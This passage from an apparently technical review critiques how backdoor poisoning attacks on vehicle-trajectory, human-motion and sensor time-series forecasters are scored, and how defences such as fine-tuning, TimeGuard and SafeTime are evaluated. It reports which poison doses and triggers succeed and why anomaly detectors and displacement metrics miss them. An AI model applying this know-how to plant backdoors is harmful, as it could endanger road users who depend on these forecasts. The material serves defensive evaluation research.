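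Messaoud and colleagues consider the combined trigger the most serious, because an attacker can carry it out with one car. With 5% of the training data poisoned and a braking target, the target error falls to about the level of the clean-input error, roughly half of the benign 8.4 m. It stays above 2 m even when every training example is poisoned. With a right turn as the target, clean-input error rises more clearly only at extreme poisoning shares such as 70%, when few normal examples remain.

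They describe the rise in clean-input error at low shares as slight, at less than one metre. That is a loose limit for a model with a 3.5 m error, since a 5% tolerance would allow only 0.18 m.

Another measure is the distance between the triggered forecasts and the unchanged true future. At a 5% share, this error rises from 3.5 to 6.7 m for the braking target, so the forecasts are on average nearer to the target than to the truth. For the right turn, it rises only to 4.6 m, which is weaker evidence that the forecasts follow the target.

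With best-of-five scoring, the benign model's target error is only 3.3 m for braking and 2.7 m for the right turn. For braking, keeping the best of five paths lowers the benign model's target error by about 5 m, as much as the 5% poison does with a single path. An evaluator who saw only a victim model's best-of-five target error could easily mistake ordinary variety among the paths for a backdoor.

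Messaoud and colleagues think that scoring only the closest path may also hide a backdoor on clean inputs, because clean ADE and FDE stay the same if the attack changes only the other paths. They leave a detailed test to later work. In the two triggered scenes they plot, all the candidate paths move towards the target, so their own attack seems to affect more than one path.

A 2024 revision of the paper argues that ADE and FDE cannot define success or failure, and proposes the miss rate instead. A forecast is a miss if none of its endpoints lies within a set distance of the true endpoint (2 m on Argoverse). The paper reports no miss rates, and the measure would not fit its attack well, because a miss shows that every path ended too far from the true endpoint but not that any path reached the attacker's target. A better measure for this attack would be the rate at which the most probable path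 ends within 2 m of the target's endpoint, minus the same rate for a benign model.

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, which appears to be a later version of this work, adds a second dataset, Argoverse 2, and a second predictor, Wayformer. It again reports that poisoning 5% of the training examples is enough, so the original finding does not seem to be specific to Autobot.

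### An attack scored by how much it raises the error

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, adapt the two rates used for classifiers. For each input, they subtract the benign model's error $e_{\text{benign}}$ from the victim model's error $e_{\text{victim}}$. Both errors use the true future as reference. Then

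$$\mathrm{tCA}=\text{share of clean inputs with } e_{\text{victim}}-e_{\text{benign}}<0.5\text{ m},$$

$$\mathrm{tASR}=\text{share of triggered inputs with } e_{\text{victim}}-e_{\text{benign}}>1\text{ m}.$$

The one-metre limit comes from road dimensions. A 1.7 m wide car in the middle of a 3.7 m wide lane has one metre to spare on each side. The stricter limit for clean inputs is meant to catch smaller changes that a victim might notice.

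These are their results by average displacement error (ADE) at a 5% poisoning rate. The attacker designs the poison using a stand-in model, and each row uses the stand-in that gave the highest success rate. Errors are in metres.

| Dataset and predictor | Benign, clean inputs | Victim, clean inputs | Victim, triggered inputs | tCA | tASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, LaPred | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 89.1% | 77.0% |
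| nuScenes, PGP | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 | 91.0% | 74.2% |
| Argoverse, HiVT | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95.3% | 91.1% |
| Argoverse, TNT | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Argoverse, MMTransformer | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Argoverse, LaneGCN | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 86.5% | 89.2% |

Comparing the two models input by input is a strength because both rates then include the benign control. But tCA can understate serious damage. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call the attack unnoticeable, yet average clean-input error rises by between 13% and 113%. For MMTransformer, the error more than doubles, while tCA is still 82.4%. If those 82.4% of inputs got worse by less than 0.5 m, the remaining 17.6% must have got worse by more than 2.1 m on average. Some of the shortfall from 100% is also ordinary variation between training runs.

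The attack has a definite target, such as a turn towards the automated car, but tASR doesn't measure whether the forecast reaches it. A forecast that swerves the other way counts as a success if its error is large enough. tASR therefore measures only whether the attack makes forecasts worse. *DTP-Attack* (2026), a test-time attack, lists loss of accuracy as one of two main objectives, so tASR is still useful, but it doesn't show that the attacker controls the forecast.

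Best-of-several scoring makes an attack with a stated target look more successful, because only one path has to come close to the target, but makes an attack meant only to raise error look less successful, because every path has to go wrong. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues do not say how many paths their errors cover, but their clean error of 0.66 m on Argoverse is typical of best-of-six scoring. If they used it, even the closest of HiVT's six paths was 3.67 m from the truth on triggered inputs, which is stronger evidence of disruption than the same error for a single path.

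The supplement to the 2024 conference version varies the limits. For one attack, tCA rises from 84.5% to 96.0% as its limit increases from 0.25 m to 0.75 m, and tASR falls from 95.3% to 89.2% as its limit increases from 1 m to 2 m. The conclusions don't depend much on the exact limits. Some printed numbers need checking. The two rates for HiVT are 95.3% and 91.1% in the main paper but are swapped in two of the supplement's tables. In the main paper, the success rates for two, three and four attacking vehicles also match those for poisoned shares of 10%, 20% and 50% to two decimals for all four Argoverse models, so at least one of these sets was probably copied by mistake.

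### Whether displacement captures danger

The one-metre limit makes sense only for sideways error. With the same lane and car widths, a forecast that is 2 m too far to the side puts a neighbouring car a metre into the automated car's lane, and the planner may brake or swerve. If a car is driving away in the opposite direction, a forecast that puts it 10 m too far along its lane has five times the ADE but does not change the automated car's plan.

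*Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021) splits each error into a part along the true path and a part across it, which distinguishes a false braking forecast from a false lane change. The sign of the error along the path also matters. If the forecast places the car ahead farther forward than it really is, the automated car may follow too fast, while placing it too far back causes needless braking.

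Researchers doubted displacement error as a measure before anyone applied it to backdoors. Shridhar, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Beelines*, found that ADE and FDE are poor indicators of how a whole self-driving system performs. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, connected a range of predictors to two planners in a simulator. They found that driving performance correlated strongly with errors measured inside the simulator, but not strongly with errors on a fixed dataset. Their main explanation is that a forecast changes how the automated car drives, which changes what other drivers do next, and a fixed dataset can't capture those reactions.

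Bouzidi and colleagues' later tests support these doubts, showing that more accurate forecasts do not always lead to better driving. In some cases, models with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well or better. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) also ran a planner with three predictors, including Autobot, on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. Higher average displacement error (ADE) correlated with better overall driving (0.34 to 0.40) and had almost no relation to collisions.

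Da and colleagues give one correlation for each predictor, so the comparison is presumably between scenarios. Fast traffic would raise both the error in metres and the efficiency score, so the positive correlation doesn't mean that bad forecasts improve driving. The near-zero correlation with collisions matters more for a backdoor evaluation. Their proposed replacement metric also rewards variety among the paths in critical scenes, but its correlation with driving performance is only 0.18 to 0.27, so it can't substitute for a test with a planner.

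Neither of the two vehicle-path studies ran a planner. The closest test of a backdoor's consequences is *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026). It attacks a model that forecasts video from a car's front camera and passes its internal forecast to a module that plans the car's path. The attack tries to make the model forecast a future in which a certain kind of oncoming rider has vanished. *BadDreamer* poisons 5% of the video model's training data and trains the planning module only on clean data.

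On clean inputs, the best-of-ten error of the planned path falls from 37.2 to 33.8 after poisoning, so this score does not reveal the attack. In triggered scenes where the car should yield, the attacked system plans to drive on in 90.3% of cases, compared with 17.5% for a system with a clean-trained video model. When Shuai and colleagues replaced the trigger with two similar-looking objects, the attacked system planned to drive on in 29.7% and 36.8% of cases. The backdoor is fairly specific to its trigger, but similar objects may also activate it.

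Eight of the nine main success rates are multiples of 1/80 after rounding, which suggests that the test used about 80 triggered scenes. That sample is small but large enough to establish a difference of 73 percentage points. Shuai and colleagues count planned paths, not collisions, and test one system with one trigger. The best-of-ten score could also hide damage to the path the car would actually follow on clean inputs.

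An evaluator can run a similar test on a path predictor by repeating the four-cell comparison with each model connected to the same planner and counting collisions, near misses, hard braking and lane changes. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which studies a test-time attack, reports the planner's response and the collision rate alongside displacement. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collision rates and displacement at every half-second up to six seconds, which shows when a forecast starts to cause problems.

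The other vehicles in such a test can follow their recorded paths or react to the automated car. Bouzidi and colleagues chose recorded paths so that every predictor faced the same traffic, which also suits a comparison of benign and victim models. Reacting vehicles are needed to test whether sudden braking for a false forecast would cause a rear-end collision, because a recorded car will drive into the braking one even if a real driver would have stopped.

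## Re-measuring both criteria as the poison dose changes and after a defence

Papers on backdoor attacks usually report both errors at a single poison dose and without a defence, but changing the dose or applying a defence can change either error. Xu and colleagues tested their motion attack at five injection ratios and retrained victim models on clean data to see whether the backdoor would survive.

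### Injection ratios from 2% to 15%

The table gives target errors 1000 milliseconds ahead. The 0% row is the benign model.

| Injection ratio | Human3.6M with LTD | Share of benign error | CMU-Mocap with HRI | Share of benign error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 168.5 mm | 100% | 239.5 mm | 100% |
| 2% | 13.8 mm | 8% | 46.2 mm | 19% |
| 5% | 9.2 mm | 5% | 16.7 mm | 7% |
| 8% | 8.6 mm | 5% | 8.2 mm | 3% |
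| 10% | 7.1 mm | 4% | 7.4 mm | 3% |
| 15% | 5.8 mm | 3% | 6.9 mm | 3% |

On Human3.6M, altering 2% of the examples achieves 95% of the reduction in attacker-target error that altering 15% achieves. On CMU-Mocap, it achieves 83%. The attack still works at the lowest ratio tested, so the experiment doesn't show the minimum amount of poison it needs. Clean-input error shows no trend on either dataset. On CMU-Mocap, it stays between 87.0 and 89.9 mm, compared with 89.1 mm for the benign model.

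Xu and colleagues say that the target error gradually decreases as the poisoning ratio rises. That is true at 1000 milliseconds, but at 560 milliseconds on Human3.6M the errors are 13.5, 7.2, 11.0, 9.2 and 6.0 mm in order of increasing ratio. With one training run per ratio, differences of a few millimetres at ratios above 5% could be chance.

At a 2% poison dose, the target error is more than three times as high on CMU-Mocap with HRI as on Human3.6M with LTD. The dataset and the architecture both change, so the experiment can't separate their effects. HRI may need more poisoned examples than LTD, or the movements in CMU-Mocap may make the trigger harder to learn. The target on CMU-Mocap is also further from an ordinary forecast, but even after dividing by the benign error, the target error is 19% on CMU-Mocap and 8% on Human3.6M. If CMU-Mocap has fewer training examples, the same 2% dose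 also gives the model fewer poisoned examples to learn from.

Testing the two missing combinations at 2% would separate the effects of dataset and architecture. If HRI on Human3.6M also had an error near 46 mm and LTD on CMU-Mocap had one near 14 mm, the architecture would explain the difference. Xu and colleagues tested all four combinations at 10%, where the errors are between 7.1 and 8.9 mm, but those results can't separate the two effects because every model has learned the response almost completely at that dose.

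### What a 3% dose means with sliding windows

Each poisoning event in the standard traffic attack alters 11 consecutive steps (four for the trigger and seven for the target), which changes 34 training windows. A window covers 24 steps, so it contains an altered step if it starts at any of the 11 altered steps or the 23 steps before them.

These 34 windows teach the model different things:

| Altered steps in the history | Altered steps in the future | Windows |
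|---|---|---|
| None | Part or all of the stretch | 12 |
| Part of the trigger | The rest of the trigger and the whole target | 3 |
| The whole trigger | The whole target | 1 |
| The whole trigger and the start of the target | The rest of the target | 6 |
| Part or all of the stretch | None | 12 |

Only one of 34 windows has the complete trigger in its history and the complete target in its future. When Lin and colleagues optimise their triggers, they count a window only if its history contains the whole trigger, and they weight it by the fraction of the target that falls in its future. Seven windows meet this condition, and their weights sum to four.

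The attack's stated dose of 3% is the share of time steps chosen for poisoning, each with its own trigger and target. If the attacker chose these time steps at random, about 3% of the windows would contain a complete trigger and target. But the attack would alter more than a quarter of all time steps on the attacked sensors, and almost two thirds of the training windows would contain at least one altered reading. The real attack chooses time steps that are hard to forecast, which may be close together, so an evaluator should count the affected windows in the poisoned data.

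A 10% dose means something different in the motion attack, where the attacker alters whole examples and each one contains a complete trigger and target. Xiang and colleagues also count training windows, but their attacker alters each window separately, so changing one doesn't affect its neighbours. Their training objective also gives the backdoor its own weight, so a poisoning ratio of 1% doesn't mean that the poison makes up 1% of what the model learns from.

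Plotting these attacks against a single "injection ratio" axis would be misleading. An evaluation should report the number of poisoning events, the share of readings altered, and the shares of windows that contain a complete trigger and target or any altered reading, with each share reported separately.

The dose on sensor data also has two parts, the share of time steps and the share of sensors. Obioma and colleagues tested smaller doses of BACKTIME on PEMS03 with FEDformer:

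| Time steps poisoned | Sensors attacked | Implanted effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 0.806 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.681 |
| 3% | 10% | 0.578 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.113 |

Most of the effect remains after either reduction alone, but not after both. An evaluator who lowered only one part of the dose at a time would overestimate how well the attack works at low doses. The result also depends on the dataset. On Weather, lowering the share of time steps from 3% to 1% halves the effect, from 0.949 to 0.468.

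Lin and colleagues found that attacking more sensors first lowers the target error and then raises it. They suggest that relations among many attacked sensors are harder to learn. Another possible cause is that the target error is averaged over a different set of sensors at each dose. Measuring the error on a fixed group of sensors that the attacker alters at every dose would rule this out.

### Acceleration, jerk and bone length

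More poison gives the person training the model more chances to notice it. Xu and colleagues test whether their altered sequences look natural with three measures. Acceleration is the change in a joint's velocity from one frame to the next, and jerk is the change in acceleration. If a joint is at 0, 10, 20 and 45 mm in four successive frames, its velocities are 10, 10 and 25 mm per frame, its accelerations are 0 and 15, and its jerk is 15. The third measure is the change in each bone's length between frames, which should be close to zero because bones don't stretch. For a sequence of $F$ frames with $K$ joints and $B$ bones,

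$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{K(F-2)}\sum_{j,n}\left\|\ddot p_{j,n}\right\|^2,\qquad \mathrm{BLC}=\frac{1}{B(F-1)}\sum_{l,n}\left|S_{l,n+1}-S_{l,n}\right|,$$

where $\ddot p_{j,n}$ is the acceleration of joint $j$ at frame $n$ and $S_{l,n}$ the length of bone $l$. Jerk has the same form as acceleration, with the third derivative in place of the second.

| Measure | Human3.6M, clean | Human3.6M, poisoned | CMU-Mocap, clean | CMU-Mocap, poisoned |
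|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 44.14 | 43.65 | 13.79 | 13.61 |
| Maximum jerk | 72.66 | 75.72 | 23.14 | 24.58 |
| Average bone-length change | 238.87 | 239.08 | 337.19 | 337.35 |

The clean and poisoned values are close, but the first two rows are maxima, so one vigorous sequence can determine each value. If the alteration made a quiet eating sequence ten times as jerky, the maximum might not change. For acceleration, each sequence's value is also an average over 73 frames, so a sudden change when the target begins has little effect on it. A better test would compare each altered sequence with its own original and report the largest value in any single frame.

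If the bone-length values are in millimetres, they must be mislabelled, because bones in clean recordings don't change by 24 cm between frames a twenty-fifth of a second apart. The table may list average bone lengths instead, and an average could stay the same while individual bones stretch and shrink.

This distortion can occur because the attacker adds another person's joint movements to the last input pose. Suppose a 300 mm upper arm hangs straight down in that pose, while the arm in the source recording swings from horizontal to straight down. Adding the swing moves the elbow 300 mm down and 300 mm back, which makes the upper arm 671 mm long.

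All three measures also assess each sequence separately. Thousands of altered examples may share the same arm movement and the same joint displacements after the trigger, so a search for repeated movements could find them even if each one looked natural. Xu and colleagues did not run such a search or ask people to inspect the sequences.

### Anomaly-detector scores near 0.5

For sensor data, Lin and colleagues used two anomaly detectors, USAD and GDN, neural networks that learn what normal readings look like and give unusual ones a high score. The usual measure of a detector's performance is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

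USAD detects BACKTIME with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.54 on all five datasets. GDN's AUC is between 0.53 and 0.54 on four of them and 0.645 on Weather. Liu and colleagues used only USAD, on the three traffic datasets, and report AUCs of 0.49 to 0.53 for TDBA and 0.53 to 0.57 for BACKTIME. In both papers, the detectors were trained on the clean test set and then applied to the poisoned training set.

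Neither paper planted an obvious anomaly to check that the detectors could find one. This matters because USAD correctly flagged no altered moments at its chosen threshold on four of Lin and colleagues' five datasets. Its F1-score, which combines the share of altered moments found with the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore zero on those four.

Xiang and colleagues did include this control. When they shifted readings by three standard deviations, the same two detectors reached AUCs of 0.63 to 1.00. On three electricity-transformer datasets poisoned with BACKTIME, the detectors reached AUCs of 0.60 to 0.80. Their forecasts were longer, so this doesn't contradict the earlier results, but the detectors' AUC on BACKTIME data clearly isn't always near 0.5.

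A detector with a good AUC isn't necessarily useful either. GDN has an AUC of 0.80 for BACKTIME on the ETTh2 dataset, but it detects only 5.8% of the poison when the threshold is set to allow 5% false alarms. On Exchange, a currency dataset, GDN has an AUC of 0.94 for the obvious shifts but detects only 4.4% of them at the same false-alarm rate. Its failure to detect *BadTime*'s triggers on Exchange is therefore no evidence that they are well hidden.

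These detectors look for unusual moments, but a backdoor attacker has to repeat a pattern. Obioma and colleagues looked for repetition and detected 99.8% of the series attacked with BACKTIME and TDBA. Scores near 0.5 therefore show only that this kind of detector fails.

### Fine-tuning a motion model

A defender can try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on trusted data. Xu and colleagues gave the defender 30% of the original clean examples and trained for 30 more epochs. At 1000 milliseconds on Human3.6M, the target error rose from 7.1 to 21.7 mm. Since this is still well below the clean-input error, which is 122.7 mm after fine-tuning, they conclude that the attack survives.

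The conclusion is right, but the proper reference for the target error is the benign model's target error of 168.5 mm, because clean-input error only measures how hard real movement is to predict. At 80 milliseconds, fine-tuning raises the target error to 9.3 mm. This is close to the clean-input error of 12.0 mm, so the backdoor could appear almost gone, but the benign model's target error at that horizon is 37.1 mm.

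Xiang and colleagues define a removal rate that makes the better comparison:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{defended}}-E_{\text{victim}}}{E_{\text{benign}}-E_{\text{victim}}},$$

where each $E$ is a target error. The rate is 0% if the defence changes nothing and 100% if the defended model is as far from the target as a benign one. For the motion attack at 1000 milliseconds, it is (21.7 − 7.1) / (168.5 − 7.1) = 9%. Fine-tuning triples the target error but removes only a small part of the backdoor. On CMU-Mocap the error rises from 7.4 to 16.1 mm, a removal rate of 4%.

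Testing against one fine-tuning schedule isn't enough to call an attack robust, since a higher learning rate or more data might remove much more of the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues varied the amount of clean data in their own test of *BadTime* with TimesNet. They also tried fine-pruning, which removes the parts of the network least active on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the rest. The table gives removal rates averaged over three seeds.

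| Dataset and defence | 5% of the data | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, fine-tuning | 52.0% | 65.4% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| ETTh1, fine-pruning | 67.9% | 75.4% | 86.5% | 96.3% |
| ETTm1, fine-tuning | 18.0% | 28.9% | 57.1% | 85.7% |
| ETTm1, fine-pruning | 53.5% | 69.4% | 81.0% | 98.2% |
| Weather, fine-tuning | 19.5% | 34.2% | 65.5% | 94.5% |
| Weather, fine-pruning | 20.5% | 30.0% | 47.9% | 62.0% |

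Testing only at 10% would suggest that *BadTime* largely survives fine-tuning on two of the three datasets, while testing only at 50% would suggest that fine-tuning nearly always works. Clean-input error stays within 0.05 of the benign model's throughout, so the victim can't use it to tell whether the backdoor is gone, as Xiang and colleagues point out.

Both groups assume that the defender has clean data. Obioma and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the poisoned data itself, which lowered BACKTIME's success rate only from 0.795 to 0.783. Fine-tuning on a clean part of the series lowered it to 0.552.

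### How TimeGuard and SafeTime work

Defences that discard suspicious training examples work poorly on sensor data. Nguyen and colleagues found that poisoned windows become as easy to fit as clean ones within a few epochs, so high training error identifies them only briefly. Their defence, TimeGuard, evaluates each series separately at each time instead of accepting or rejecting whole windows. It starts training with a small pool of data that seems reliable, based on how the model learns it and how it relates to neighbouring data. As training continues, it adds data that has a low training error and passes a distance criterion meant to keep out poisoned windows that closely resemble one another.

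SafeTime changes the data before training begins. It relies on the fact that an attacker has to repeat some shared change in the futures that follow the trigger, or the model would have nothing consistent to learn. The method has four main steps:

1. Find movements that are unusual for the time of day.
2. Test whether the pattern around them recurs more strongly than the pattern at the same time on other days, which allows for rush hours and other routines.
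3. Check that the repetition remains after other series have explained as much of the movement as they can.
4. Replace all training futures of the flagged series with estimates calculated from the unflagged series.

The defence leaves the histories unchanged, including any triggers, but replaces the values that follow them with estimates of ordinary readings. Any forecasting model can then be trained on the resulting data.

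### Comparing a defended model with a clean-trained one

Obioma and colleagues tested both defences on five datasets and six architectures. The "perfect detection" column shows results for models trained after the researchers gave the program the exact series and time steps that the attacker had altered. Changes in clean-input error are relative to the undefended victim model.

| Attack and measurement | Undefended | TimeGuard | SafeTime | Perfect detection | Clean-trained |
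|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKTIME, success rate | 0.795 | 0.311 | 0.138 | 0.132 | 0.230 |
| BACKTIME, change in clean-input error | – | +3.9% | −8.0% | −9.8% | −10.7% |
| TDBA, success rate | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.320 | 0.307 | 0.489 |
| TDBA, change in clean-input error | – | +6.2% | −3.9% | −4.5% | −6.0% |

Comparing a defended model with both an undefended model and a clean-trained model shows how much the defence changed the error and how much of the poison's damage remains. Under BACKTIME, SafeTime lowers clean-input error by 8.0% relative to the undefended models, while training on clean data lowers it by 10.7%, so the SafeTime models are still roughly 3% worse than models that never saw the poison. TimeGuard raises the error by 3.9%, which puts it about 16% above that of the clean-trained models. On Electricity, where the poison does most harm to clean forecasts, SafeTime lowers the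 error by 30% on average, but its mean error of 434 is still 18% above the clean-trained models' 369.

The clean-trained model also gives a realistic goal for the success rate. Models without a backdoor have a success rate of 0.230 on BACKTIME's triggered inputs, so a defence doesn't need to reach zero. TimeGuard lowers the rate from 0.795 to 0.311, which is 86% of the way to 0.230. Under TDBA, the undefended and clean-trained rates are too close for such a percentage to be meaningful.

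SafeTime's rates are even lower because its data train the model not to respond to the triggers. Comparing clean-input errors on windows that end in a sharp natural rise or fall would show whether the model also fails to respond to real movements of a similar shape.

On PEMS03, Obioma and colleagues' results for TimeGuard agree with those of its inventors, Nguyen and colleagues, even though Obioma and colleagues have an interest in making a rival defence look weak. Under BACKTIME, clean-input error rises by 2.2% in Obioma and colleagues' test and 2.5% in Nguyen and colleagues', and the target error reaches 37.5 and 39.3 vehicles respectively. The average attack success rate under TimeGuard is high mostly because of the Weather dataset, where it is still 0.692. The average across the other four datasets is 0.216.

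Nguyen and colleagues compare defended models only with undefended ones. They warn of "false wins", in which the target error rises because the model has become worse at forecasting in general, and they propose a score that penalises this. With $P$ and $C$ for the defended model's target error and clean-input error, and $P_0$ and $C_0$ for the undefended model's,

$$\mathrm{FDER}=\frac{1}{2}\left[1+\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{P_0}{P}\right)-\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{C_0}{C}\right)\right].$$

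A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The penalty is too weak to exclude false wins: a defence that doubled the clean-input error and multiplied the target error by ten would score 0.70, more than the 0.59 that fine-tuning scores against BACKTIME on PEMS03. Reporting the two errors separately is safer.

The score also improves whenever the forecast moves away from the attacker's target, even if it gets no closer to the truth. Against random triggers on PEMS03, TimeGuard raises the target error from 17.8 to 104.7 vehicles, but the triggered forecasts could be either accurate or badly disturbed. Measuring their distance from the true future, for both the defended model and a clean-trained one, would distinguish the two cases.

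### Where SafeTime damages clean forecasts

SafeTime can remove a backdoor but make forecasts on clean inputs much worse. Under DEBA-MTS on Weather, it lowers the success rate from 1.000 to 0.015 but raises the clean-input error from 10.12 to 30.34. It flags all six attacked series but also nine of the 15 unattacked ones, so it must rebuild 15 of the 21 series from the other six. Under IFBA, clean-input error rises by between 4.7% and 31.6% on four datasets. These results are for FEDformer. In the main tests on BACKTIME and TDBA, by contrast, the error rises by no more than 5% for any combination of dataset and architecture.

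Obioma and colleagues also tested SafeTime against attackers who knew how it works, and it removed most of the implanted effect in most of these tests.

A smaller poison dose isn't always easier to defend against. When BACKTIME is used against FEDformer on Weather, SafeTime lowers the clean-input error by 0.8% at the standard 3% dose but raises it by 83% at a 1% dose, where it also leaves an attack success rate of 0.172. Errors on Weather vary a lot between training runs, so the 83% increase needs to be checked with more seeds. Until then, a good result at the standard dose doesn't guarantee that the defence is safe to use on data with less poison.
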